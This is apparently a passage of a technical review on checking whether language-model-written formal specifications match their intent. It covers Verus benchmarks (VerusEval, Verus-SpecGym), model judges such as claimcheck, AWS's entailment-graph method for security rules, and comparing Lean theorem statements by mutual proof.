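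In one task, the vacuity check misses a specification that is too weak. The program should return a shortest list from a collection of lists, so for the collection [1, 2] and [3] it should return [3]. The generated specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection, so it also permits [9]. This specification is not vacuous, because it excludes [1, 2]. A test with the wrong output [9] would expose the flaw, and so would the logical comparison, because the generated postcondition does not imply the reference one.

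The checks flagged very different numbers of accepted files:

| Check | What it requires | Files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | The generated specification | 104 (1.5%) |
| Tests | Reference program and specification | 1,672 (23.6%) |
| Logical comparison | Reference specification | 3,765 (53.2%) |
| At least one of the three | | 3,790 (53.5%) |

All three checks finished without raising a flag on 42.3% of the accepted files. Another 4.2% had no flag but at least one incomplete check.

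The only check here that needs no reference therefore caught very little. It would also miss most of the weak expert postconditions in the previous section, because five of the six that a constant answer satisfies still exclude some outputs and so are not vacuous. But the check takes few resources to run, and it can reveal a problem with a particular system. With GPT-4o, the system AutoVerus got more files accepted than its rival StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%), yet about 13% of its specifications had a provably vacuous postcondition, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. The check also found 17 vacuous specifications that no comparison with a reference could have exposed, because their references were equivalent to them and also vacuous.

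Acceptance rates were a poor guide to quality in other comparisons too. Within StarVerus, DeepSeek-Reasoner got 24 percentage points more tasks accepted than Llama 4 Maverick, but there was no clear difference in how many of the two models' specifications matched the reference.

### What the tests miss

Of the 4,749 files that passed every available test, Verus proved only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. It proved 78.7% at least as strong as the reference, which is a better measure of informativeness because a specification that guarantees more than the reference is not too weak. The remaining 21.3% may be too weak despite passing every test.

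To measure the tests more directly, Wang and colleagues took specifications equivalent to their references and changed them in a known direction. They kept 943 changed versions that Verus still accepted.

| Change | Versions | Caught by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition permits fewer inputs | 394 | 99% |
| Precondition permits more inputs | 62 | 74% |
| Postcondition permits more outputs | 415 | 80% |
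| Postcondition permits fewer outputs | 72 | 0% |

A test reveals a change only if one version of the specification accepts it and the other rejects it. In one task, the precondition required *N* to be positive and an array to have length *N*. The tests missed the deletion of the first requirement because every invalid input in them also broke the second. Wang and colleagues recommend using invalid inputs that each break a different requirement, and wrong outputs that each break a different guarantee.

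The zero in the last row has another cause. Verus accepted the changed file, so the program still meets the stricter postcondition. The correct outputs in the tests come from a reference program that presumably behaves the same way, so none of them can show that the postcondition is too strict. Showing that would require adding a different output that is also correct.

The 943 versions came from simple edits, such as deleting a clause or changing "greater than" to "at least". The rates may differ for mistakes that models make on their own.

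### Why a failed proof is not a counterexample

The logical comparison flags a file when Verus fails to prove an implication. The implication may still be true because, as with VeriEquivBench's equivalence score, the prover may have missed a proof. A counterexample, such as the output [9] above, is stronger evidence because anyone can check that one specification permits it and the other does not.

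VerusEval also raises false alarms because it compares postconditions on all inputs, including those the preconditions exclude, where a difference has no practical effect. The subset reward in *Re:Form* avoids this by assuming the reference precondition. Wang and colleagues left that assumption out so that each failed proof would point to a single clause.

For 55% of the flagged files, failed proofs were the only evidence of a problem. Most of the others had a counterexample from the tests, and some were provably vacuous. Of all accepted files, about 42% passed every check, about 24% had fairly firm evidence of a fault, and the remaining third were undecided.

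Provers can fail often even on good specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications by hand for 164 short tasks in the proof assistant Rocq, and experts reviewed them. Six models then had to prove that each specification accepts the task's correct test cases. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on every test for only 30.5% of the specifications. Some of the remaining specifications may contain mistakes, but since experts reviewed them, the prover probably caused most of the failures.

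Proving equivalence was harder still. For 29 tasks, both a human-written and a model-written specification had passed the tests. The prover showed that 9 of these pairs were equivalent, proved one direction for 3 and proved neither direction for 17. Yang and colleagues inspected the 3 one-directional cases by hand and found that all 3 pairs were equivalent. Stronger provers should leave fewer pairs undecided, but a failed proof will still leave open whether the two specifications differ.

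### Faults in the references

A mismatch can also come from a faulty reference. In VerusEval, the comparison flagged 3,765 files, and 1,599 of them had specifications provably at least as strong as the reference. Some of these may demand too much, but others may include a requirement that the reference wrongly omits.

Wang and colleagues selected 61 of the 762 references for review. They chose references that were provably vacuous or that were weaker, in the same way, than specifications from at least three models. Two independent judges agreed on 57 of the 61, and a domain expert made the final decisions. The review found 36 candidate defects: 20 omitted a guarantee, 7 misstated a condition, 6 were vacuous and 3 involved a property that a Verus specification cannot express.

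These 61 references were selected because they looked suspicious, so 36 out of 61 does not estimate the defect rate across the benchmark. The reviewers also compared each reference with its program, not with the original task, so they could have missed a reference that accurately described a faulty program.

One of the 36 has the same gap as the second postcondition in the opening section. The task was to find the smallest element of an array, but the reference did not require the result to be in the array. According to a comment in the file, the requirement was lost when the reference was translated from Dafny. All 11 accepted specifications for this task, from five models, included the missing requirement, and all had failed the comparison. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, Verus proved 10 of them equivalent to it. The other failed only because the comparison included empty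 arrays, which the task excludes.

Agreement between models was a useful reason to check the reference here, even though models often share mistakes. It could not have shown whether the models or the reference was right.

Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints a reference specification for calculating a triangle's area from its base and height. Its brackets are misplaced, so the whole condition applies only when the base is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the reference accepts 999 as the area. The model's own specification required the correct answer, 3.

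### Tests from attempts to break programs

*Verus-SpecGym* uses no reference specifications. Its 581 tasks come from the contest site Codeforces. For each task, a model reads a problem in plain English and writes a precondition and a postcondition, which the benchmark runs on hidden tests.

Verus specifications are logical statements, not programs, so running one takes some work. The benchmark first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a test. If Verus can prove neither, a tool translates the specification into ordinary Rust code. For example, "every element from position 0 to *n* is positive" becomes a loop that checks each position. This translation works only if such ranges are finite, but for at least 86% of the problems, some model wrote a specification that could be run and passed every test.

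The official Codeforces tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs, so they cannot show that a specification permits too much. Most of the tests that a specification should reject come from "hacks". On Codeforces, a competitor can try to break someone else's program, after it has passed the official tests, by submitting a difficult input. Each hack supplies one or more tests:

- If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too.
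- If the input is valid and the program's output is wrong, the precondition should accept the input and the postcondition should reject the output.
- If the input is valid and the program's output is correct, the specification should accept both.

These wrong outputs come from real programs that had already passed a test suite, so they are more likely than SpecRL's model-generated ones to resemble mistakes that a weak specification would let through.

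The next table shows how six models from the first half of 2026 did. Each had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

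About 110 of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every test case they should accept but also accepted at least one they should reject. In one problem, the program must sort the whole numbers in a range into pairs with no common divisor above 1. The model's postcondition required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. For the range from 3 to 6, a hacked program had output the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6). The specification accepted this, although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

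Other errors made specifications too strict. One problem guarantees that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a point, but GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left this out of the precondition. A correct program relies on that guarantee, so it might be impossible to verify against their specifications.

Failing to understand the problem does not explain most of these mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification for 187 problems that had a unique correct output for every input and a recorded attempt at the program. It solved 153 of them in Python.

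Its specifications also varied between attempts. In three runs, it solved 439 of the 581 problems at least once but only 202 every time. For the other 237, it wrote at least one specification that passed and one that failed. Some of the failures did not compile, but many of the rest would probably give a different result from the passing specification on some input, so the search for distinguishing inputs could be applied to specifications as well as programs.

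Verus-SpecGym needs no reference specification, but it does need labelled tests, whose labels come from Codeforces' own checking programs. A trusted label is a small reference, so the method is not strictly reference-free. For a new program with no competitors trying to break it, people would have to label examples themselves. This is easier than writing a full specification, but it requires many varied tests. In Verus-SpecGym, 25 to 50 tests of each kind exposed most of the detectable errors, though this estimate excludes errors that none of the available tests expose.

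### Preconditions that exclude required inputs

Tests can also give a perfect score to a useless specification if they examine only the postcondition. Nair and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with specifications they wrote themselves for one task: given a whole number *x*, return any larger whole number *y*. For each of their inputs, −1, 0 and 1, the postcondition should accept the outputs *x* + 1 and *x* + 2 and reject *x* and *x* − 1.

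| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True | *y* ≥ *x* | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| True | *y* = *x* + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| False | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last specification has a perfect postcondition but permits no input.

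Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models make this mistake, but VerusEval provides a partial answer. Only about 0.1% of its accepted files had a precondition that provably no input can satisfy. In roughly 9%, Verus failed to prove that the precondition allows every input the reference allows, though some of these failures will be false alarms.

VerusEval counts a wrong output as rejected only if the precondition accepts the input, and Verus-SpecGym tests valid inputs separately. A user can detect an impossible precondition by testing it on a few inputs they know the program must handle, even without knowing the correct outputs.

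### Asking a model to compare the specification with the request

A model judge can compare a specification with an English request without tests. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex graded its own specifications after seeing the problem and a few sample tests. It approved 49 (26%) of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed the hidden tests, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed.

Such a judge is still useful as a filter. Of the specifications that compiled, 36% were wrong, compared with 14% of those the judge approved. People can use measured error rates like these to correct an overall estimate of quality (see the section on audits), but not to identify the 49 wrong specifications the judge approved.

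A judge's score can depend on what it compares a specification with. In VerusEval, a judge that compared each accepted specification with its program gave an average score of 0.93 out of 1. When the same model compared the specifications with the references instead, the average was 0.78.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suspected that a judge that has read the request tends to interpret the specification as matching it. Their tool therefore gives the judge an English translation in place of the specification. As in VeriEquivBench, a model that has not seen the request writes the translation. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification described removing the last. The translation read "all elements except the last one", and the judge detected the difference.

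Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement, some faithful and some not. The formal statements are either Dafny program specifications or mathematical theorem statements. All 182 unfaithful Dafny specifications had passed the verifier. About a third of the 3,234 pairs contain harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so a judge cannot do well just by noticing that a statement was edited.

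The score below is the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the translations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees request and statement | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
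| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

When Amster and colleagues showed the translator the request instead of hiding it, the share of unfaithful statements that the judge rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

However, most of claimcheck's advantage over the better-informed single judge came from accepting more faithful statements, not from catching more unfaithful ones. For Dafny, claimcheck caught slightly more of the unfaithful specifications than the single judge did (94.5% versus 92.3%). For Lean, it caught fewer (88.4% versus 95.9%) and so missed almost three times as many. Someone mainly concerned with uninformative or misdirected statements might prefer the single judge for Lean.

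The advantage also shrank with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% with a single direct comparison. Adding the translation to the list changed its score by at most a point. In this experiment, the judge also saw the formal statement, a variant that had done worse than the standard version with Claude.

Amster and colleagues created many of the unfaithful statements with mechanical edits. Simple negation accounts for 92% of those in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and it is much easier to notice than a missing requirement. They also cite an earlier paper, *Mathesis*, which compared checks on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. Translating back into English scored 0.65 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.85 for direct comparison. *Mathesis* used a different model, so the results do not directly conflict, but claimcheck's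 advantage may not carry over to mistakes that models make on their own.

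## Ordering security rules by logical strength at Amazon Web Services

A model judge that compares a whole specification with a whole request must give one verdict on everything. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) split that verdict into smaller questions. They did the work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose customers describe the servers, storage and permissions they want in files called templates. AWS publishes many rules, written in English, that templates should follow. Checking a template automatically requires translating each rule into a logical formula, but a language model that translates the same rule ten times may produce several formulas with different meanings.

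Acar and Goldweber keep all the formulas instead of picking one at the outset. A solver, a program that decides logical questions automatically, orders the formulas by entailment. The model then answers one narrow question about each step from a stronger formula to a weaker one. The method does not require a formula that anyone already trusts.

### Enforcing a rule and relying on it

One example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Whether a formula captures the rule well enough depends on what people use the formula for.

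The company that runs the service *enforces* the rule by rejecting any configuration that fails the formula. Every configuration that passes must comply with the intended rule, so the formula must be *sufficient*, meaning that it entails the intended rule. If the formula is too strong, the company rejects some acceptable configurations but still allows no violations.

A customer *relies* on the rule by assuming that a service someone else runs follows it. The customer must not assume more than the rule guarantees, so the intent must entail the formula, making the formula a *necessary* condition for the intent. If the formula is weaker than the intent, the customer knows less than they could but believes nothing false.

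It is therefore dangerous to enforce a formula that is too weak or to rely on one that is too strong. Acar and Goldweber call a selection *safe* if it can be wrong only in the direction that is harmless for how the formula will be used.

### Building and searching the graph

For the payment rule, Acar and Goldweber discuss five hand-picked candidates:

1. Every request carries a client certificate and a signed token that authorises payments.
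2. Every request carries a client certificate and comes from an approved network address.
3. Every request carries a client certificate.
4. Every request carries some valid credential, such as a certificate, token or key.
5. Every request that actually reaches the service carries some valid credential.

The solver first groups formulas that entail each other into equivalence clusters. It then builds an *entailment graph* by drawing an arrow from each cluster to every strictly weaker one. Here the first two candidates both entail the third, the third entails the fourth, and the fourth entails the fifth. Neither of the first two entails the other. The graph also includes "false", which entails everything, and "true", which everything entails, so that a search always has a starting point.

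Let *A* be a stronger formula and *B* a weaker one. There are two ways to describe the gap between them:

- The *co-residual* covers the situations that *B* permits and *A* forbids. As a formula, it is "*B* and not *A*".
- The *residual* is the least that one must add to *B* to get *A* back. As a formula, it is "if *B*, then *A*".

If *A* requires a certificate and a token while *B* requires only a certificate, the co-residual covers configurations in which every request has a certificate but some request lacks a token.

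A downward search looks for formulas that are safe to enforce. It starts from the strongest candidates and moves from a formula *A* to a weaker formula *B* only if the extra situations *B* permits, called the co-residual, all comply with the rule. If *A* is already known to be sufficient, *B* is sufficient exactly when everything in the co-residual complies, because *A* permits everything else that *B* permits. The search ends at the *sufficient frontier*, the weakest candidates that entail the intent.

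An upward search looks for formulas that are safe to rely on. It starts from the weakest candidates and moves to a stronger one only if the rule guarantees the residual. It ends at the *necessary frontier*, the strongest candidates that the intent entails.

The rule is in English, so a solver cannot decide these steps. A language model decides them instead, and Acar and Goldweber call it the *entailment oracle*. It receives both formulas, the residual and co-residual, the rule, and an English description of the context. It looks for a counterexample, such as a configuration that the weaker formula newly permits but the rule forbids. The model answers five times, and the search moves on only if most answers are "yes".

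The two frontiers enclose the intended meaning from both sides. What lies between them is the *ambiguity residue*:

(necessary frontier) and not (sufficient frontier) and (context)

If a frontier has several members, they are joined with "or" in the sufficient frontier and with "and" in the necessary frontier. Any situation the context allows then certainly complies with the rule, certainly violates it, or falls in the residue. If the residue is empty, the rule has only one meaning in that context.

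The arrows depend only on the formulas, so one graph works for every context. Acar and Goldweber describe these results for the payment rule:

| Context | Safe to enforce | Safe to rely on | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network | Certificate and token | Certificate and token | Nothing |
| Trusted internal network | A valid credential on every request | A valid credential on requests that arrive | Whether a service with no traffic yet must already enforce credentials |
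| Regulations require two independent layers | Certificate and token, or certificate and approved address | Certificate | Whether a different second layer would do |

The oracle's answer in the last row is questionable. It accepts that two layers imply a certificate, but a token and an approved address would also be two layers. A customer who assumed there was a certificate could therefore be wrong. The search logic is correct here, and the mistake comes from the oracle's plausible "yes".

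### The API Gateway case

API Gateway is an AWS service that receives requests for an application and passes them on. One of the rules requires all methods in an API Gateway stage to have logging enabled. A stage is a deployed version of the interface, and a method is a type of request, such as GET or PUT. AWS's *api-gw-execution-logging-enabled* page describes this check in nearly the same words. Neither version specifies what should happen if a stage's list of methods is empty.

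The model's ten candidate formulas fell into four clusters, which form a single chain from strongest to weakest:

| Candidates in cluster | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | There are methods, and they are all logged |
| 4 | If there are methods, they are all logged |
| 1 | Weaker than the above |
| 2 | Weakest |

A majority vote picks the cluster with four candidates. That cluster also matches the literal reading, since in standard logic "all methods have logging" is vacuously true when there are no methods.

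The downward search starts at the top of the chain and stops there, because nothing in the rule or its context implies that a stage with no methods complies. The upward search starts at the bottom and moves up to "if there are methods, they are all logged". It stops there because the rule does not clearly require any methods to exist.

To calculate the residue, write *M* for "there are methods" and *L* for "every method is logged":

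(if *M*, then *L*) and not (*M* and *L*) = not *M*

The residue is therefore "no methods". Semantic entropy, the usual measure of disagreement among candidates, depends on how they are spread across the clusters, and here it is 1.846 bits. This shows that the candidates disagree, but the residue is needed to identify what they disagree about. Someone who cannot read the formulas can still say whether a stage with no methods should pass. Acar and Goldweber have not yet tested such questions on users.

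The answer here is no, so the three-candidate cluster is right and the majority is wrong. A check that AWS wrote by hand supports this. According to AWS's *Amazon API Gateway controls*, a stage fails if its list of method settings is missing or empty. In the page's example of a failing template, the interface has a GET and a PUT method, but the stage has no settings for them. An empty list therefore doesn't mean there is nothing to log, and the majority's formula would approve a working interface with no logs.

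AWS's check is stricter than even the winning formula, because it also requires a catch-all setting that turns on logging for every method and path. A stage that lists only one method, with logging on, would seem to satisfy "there are methods, and they are all logged", but it would fail AWS's check. If that check expresses the real intent, none of the ten candidates was strong enough. This would not have shown up in the residue, because the oracle never flagged the strongest formula.

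### What the proofs guarantee

Acar and Goldweber proved three results and checked them in Lean. In these results, "sound" and "complete" describe the oracle's answers, not specifications. A sound oracle accepts only true entailments, and a complete one accepts every true entailment it has to judge.

- **Safety:** If the oracle is sound, every formula in the sufficient frontier is safe to enforce and every formula in the necessary frontier is safe to rely on. This holds whatever candidates the model wrote.
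- **Tightness:** If the oracle is also complete, the frontiers contain the weakest sufficient candidates and the strongest necessary ones in the pool.
- **Exact recovery:** Suppose the pool also *covers* the intent, meaning that in this context the intent is equivalent to some of the candidates joined by "or". The downward search then recovers the intent exactly. If "and" joins the candidates instead, the upward search recovers it.

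Whether the searches can recover the intent exactly depends on how it combines the candidates. For example, if the intent is "(*X* and *Y*) or *Z*" and the pool contains *X*, *Y* and *Z* but not "*X* and *Y*", neither search recovers it.

A poor candidate pool makes the result stricter than necessary, but not unsafe. In the worst case, the sufficient frontier contains only "false", and the system should report that it found no sufficient formula. Adding candidates or context can only shrink the residue.

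Safety does not require a complete oracle because wrong rejections are harmless. If the oracle wrongly rejects a step down, the search stops early at a formula that is stronger than necessary but still sufficient. If it wrongly accepts one, the search can reach a formula that permits violations. The logging case includes a harmless wrong rejection. Given that the rule requires a non-empty list, the oracle should have accepted the last step of the upward search. Its rejection would only have led a customer to assume less than the rule guarantees.

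These theorems do not show that any particular language model is a sound oracle. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence". If the oracle consistently answers according to a reading the user did not intend, the guarantee applies to that reading.

A formula can also easily be safe without being informative. "False" is always safe to enforce because it rejects everything, much as a contradiction has the greatest content in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory. "True" is always safe to rely on because it rules nothing out. We therefore need to know how often the selected formula matches the intent, as well as how often it is safe.

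### Twenty cases with an expert reference

The main experiment used 64 rules written in English for 20 types of AWS resource. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidates for each rule. For 44 of the rules, all the candidates were equivalent, so every selection method made the same choice. The comparison covers the other 20 rules.

For these, a human expert judged which formula was right. Acar and Goldweber also deployed compliant and violating templates to AWS to confirm what each rule permits. They compared four ways of selecting a formula to enforce:

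- The entailment graph, using the sufficient frontier.
- Majority vote over equivalence clusters, which picks the largest cluster.
- Universal Self-Consistency, in which a model sees the rule, its context and all the candidates, and picks the most consistent one.
- A "flat filter", which uses the same oracle without the graph. The model judges separately whether each candidate entails the rule, and the filter returns the weakest candidate that passes.

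| Method | Matches expert | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Flat filter | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The graph was both the safest and the most accurate method. 18 of its 20 choices matched the expert's, so its safety did not come just from choosing very strict formulas.

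Twenty cases is a small sample, however. A method that fails 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through 20 cases without a failure. The comparison with Universal Self-Consistency, which failed twice, is also weak evidence. If each failure were equally likely to come from either method, both would come from Universal Self-Consistency a quarter of the time. For majority vote's five failures, the corresponding chance is 1 in 32, which is better evidence. Neither Universal Self-Consistency nor majority vote aims for a sufficient formula, and majority vote doesn't use the context at all.

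The flat filter is the fairest comparison because it has the same aim, model and information as the graph, and would return the same formulas with a perfect oracle. Its five unsafe choices suggest that the model answers narrow questions about a difference more reliably than broad questions about a whole formula. On 3 of the 20 rules, the filter's answers were contradictory because it accepted a formula but rejected a stronger one that entails it.

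The six cases in which the flat filter rejected everything are harder to interpret. In the theory, the downward search starts at "false", so the oracle has to approve even the strongest candidates. The implementation assumes that the strongest candidates are all sufficient, so unlike the flat filter, it cannot reject every candidate. This assumption helped in all six cases because the pool contained the right formula, but part of the graph's advantage may come from the assumption rather than the graph.

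The published accuracy figures do not cover the 44 rules, more than two-thirds of the total, for which all ten candidates were equivalent. The graph adds nothing for these rules because there are no steps for the oracle to judge, so the method returned what the model had written. Ten equivalent formulas may still share a misreading, as independently written programs often share faults.

### How reliable the oracle was

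In the 20 cases, the oracle judged each of 111 steps five times, and all five answers agreed on about 86% of the steps. A model can give the same wrong answer five times, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the answers were right.

Acar and Goldweber therefore also measured soundness. They used the expert's formula in place of the English rule, wrote parts of the context as formulas, and had the solver check the 30 steps that the oracle had accepted. Of these, 22 were correct, 1 was wrong, and the solver could not decide the other 7 because they depended on facts stated only in English. For example, one required knowing which types of server use a particular AWS hardware design.

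The wrong answer concerned a rule about encryption keys. The counterexample has two functions, one with permission for every action and one with none. The oracle evaluated the functions one at a time and did not detect that the function with no permissions violates the rule. This error did not affect the selected formula.

This measurement required a trusted formula for each rule, so nobody could repeat it in a domain without references. There, users could check only how stable the oracle is and whether its answers contradict each other. Acar and Goldweber have not run the second check.

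The residue has a similar limitation. In 13 of the 20 cases, the frontiers overlapped, so the solver could show that the residue was empty without using the context. In the other 7, the answer depended on a context that existed only in English, so the solver could not determine whether any real ambiguity remained.

### A larger test without expert labels

To test more statements, Acar and Goldweber generated two altered versions of each of the 64 rules, which gave 192 statements. The model produced valid formulas for 176, and for 152 of these it produced at least two that were not equivalent. Non-equivalent formulas were more common than before, partly because the prompt asked for ten *different* formulas and because the oracle received only the one-line statement this time, without context.

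These statements had no expert reference, so the solver checked whether each method had chosen a formula weaker than those in the oracle's sufficient frontier. Majority vote had done so for 36 statements (23.7%) and Universal Self-Consistency for 34 (22.4%). The graph passes automatically because it selects from that frontier, and the test cannot detect the oracle's mistakes.

To look for such mistakes, a model judge reviewed the graph's selections, and Acar and Goldweber inspected the 13 that it flagged. Three were oracle errors:

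- Two statements required a setting for encrypting data in transit to be "ENABLED". The selected formula also accepted "enabled" in lower case, because the oracle reasoned that the rule did not specify capitalisation. AWS's definition of the setting allows only the upper-case form, and the lower-case one does not turn encryption on.
- Another statement required a particular entry point for code written directly into a template, and added "(Node.js and Python only)". The oracle read the words in brackets as limiting the rule to those two languages. The selected formula therefore accepted templates that used other languages, which AWS would not deploy.

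Acar and Goldweber expect that giving the oracle AWS's definitions of the settings would prevent all three errors, but they have not tested this.

In the other 10 flagged cases, none of the candidates was strong enough. In theory, the system should then report failure, but the implementation is built on the assumption that the strongest candidates are sufficient, so it returned a formula that was too weak. Acar and Goldweber count these cases as abstentions and report that the graph was safe on at least 149 of 152 statements (98.0%). Counting the formulas actually returned lowers the figure to 139 (91.4%), and someone who used this implementation to enforce rules would have been exposed to all 13 errors.

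The figure of 13 is a minimum, because nobody inspected the selections that the judge did not flag. The same model wrote the candidates, acted as the oracle and judged the results, so it could make the same mistake in all three roles. The judge was also lenient. In the earlier study, it accepted 75% of the selections made by majority vote, while the expert accepted 44%. Using a different model as judge and checking a random sample of unflagged selections would have given a better estimate.

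The solver's test also favors rules that are too strict. Joining all the candidates with "and" passed on all 152 statements. Choosing the strongest candidate passed on between 126 and 138, depending on how one counts statements with several strongest candidates. This beats majority vote (116) and Universal Self-Consistency (118), although it involves no judgment about the rule's meaning. Only the 20 cases with an expert reference show whether a method's choices were stricter than intended.

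### Choosing by agreement

Majority vote over equivalence clusters is appealing because it requires only a solver and some candidates. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) combines this kind of clustering with a second signal. A model translates each formula back into English, and another program measures how similar the translation is to the original statement.

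A vote ignores whether one cluster entails another, so it would treat the two main readings of the logging rule the same way if they contradicted each other. Its result also depends on how often the model happens to write each version. In the larger test, 33 of the 152 statements had no single largest cluster, and in 14 of these all the clusters were the same size, so the vote was effectively random. Asking for different formulas probably made ties more common. For 20 statements, the graph chose a formula outside the two largest clusters, which a method that compares only those two could not do.

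Another option is to abstain when translations of an answer into logic disagree. AWS does this in Automated Reasoning checks, a service it sells for testing chatbot answers against a company's policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how several models translate an answer into logic and a solver compares the translations. By default, the service uses three translations and approves an answer only if they all agree and the policy entails the answer.

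On a benchmark with 1,131 valid answers, requiring agreement had these effects:

| | One translation | Three that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved | 317 (28.0%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| Invalid answers approved | 27 | 10 |
| Share of approvals that were right | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| "Soundness" | 98.4% | 99.4% |

Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct ones. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. When the service became generally available, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. In this benchmark, 42.4% of all decisions were right when three translations had to agree.

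The entailment graph can use disagreements that would make such a service abstain. If one translation is stronger than another, the oracle can judge whether the difference matters. If neither entails the other, as with the two strongest candidates for the payment rule, the graph has no arrow between them and the searches evaluate each separately.

### The need for a formal vocabulary

The method needs a pool of candidate formulas, a solver that can decide whether one entails another, and an oracle that can judge the differences. The solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same terms. If one refers to "logging" and the other to "audit records", someone has to specify how the two terms are related.

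AWS makes this easy because it publishes a machine-readable definition of every type of resource, including its settings and the kinds of value they take. Acar and Goldweber's software converts these definitions into a shared vocabulary for the candidates. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a similar advantage when it turns instructions for AI agents into formal policies, because it builds its vocabulary from the definitions of the agents' tools. (It repeatedly revises one set of policies with a model critic and does not order several candidates by strength.)

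Where no such definitions exist, a model can propose the vocabulary. In Automated Reasoning checks, a model reads company policies written in English and extracts variables, such as whether it is low season, and the rules that connect them. Experts can then correct the result. But if the vocabulary omits a distinction, every candidate omits it too, so neither the graph nor the residue can reveal it. The service can at least flag text that it cannot express in its vocabulary.

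Theorem statements in mathematics already have a shared formal language, although proving that one entails another can be much harder. For answers in plain English, a model would have to judge entailments among the candidates as well as between the candidates and the question. The model could then order the candidates incorrectly, and the proofs of safety would no longer apply.

The method also does not yet work for complete program specifications. It requires a single scale from weak to strong, but a specification can become stronger through either a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition. Searching for the two parts separately can produce a pair that is unsafe together or that no program can satisfy. Acar and Goldweber leave this extension to future work. For now, their method could compare postconditions for a function like the list maximum only if the precondition were already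 fixed.

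## Comparing formal theorem statements by mutual proof

Theorem statements for the proof assistant Lean are all written in the same formal language, so a prover can compare two of them directly. The prover assumes statement P and tries to prove Q, then assumes Q and tries to prove P. A proof of Q from P shows that P is at least as strong as Q, and proofs in both directions show that P and Q are equivalent. As with program specifications, a failed attempt doesn't settle whether the implication holds.

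Two 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow differ in strength in this way. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning speeds grow without limit in finite time. Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) reports that the proof constructs a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force that together cause blow-up. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a blow-up with no outside force, as Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

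The two statements, for the same region of space, are roughly:

- **Forced:** for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, the solution blows up.
- **Unforced:** for some smooth starting flow and a force of zero, the solution blows up.

The unforced statement immediately implies the forced one, because zero is a smooth force. The converse is not immediate, because the force may cause the blow-up. For this reason, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the November result stronger.

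Before November, mutual proof would have ranked the two statements correctly, because deriving the unforced statement from the forced one would have required solving an open problem. A prover with access to both proofs can now derive either one from the other by ignoring the assumption and repeating the known proof of the conclusion. The same two statements therefore now pass the test for equivalence.

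### Why all theorems imply each other

The same shortcut works for any two theorems. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" imply each other because each has its own proof. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the more extreme example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean can now prove equivalent because it has proofs of both.

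Program specifications mostly avoid this problem because they contain free variables. The postcondition "the result is at least as large as every element" is true of some outputs and false of others, so one postcondition entails another only if it permits no outputs that the other forbids. A complete theorem statement has no free variables, so it is either true or false. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's terms, no theorem excludes any state in which the axioms hold, so all theorems exclude the same states.

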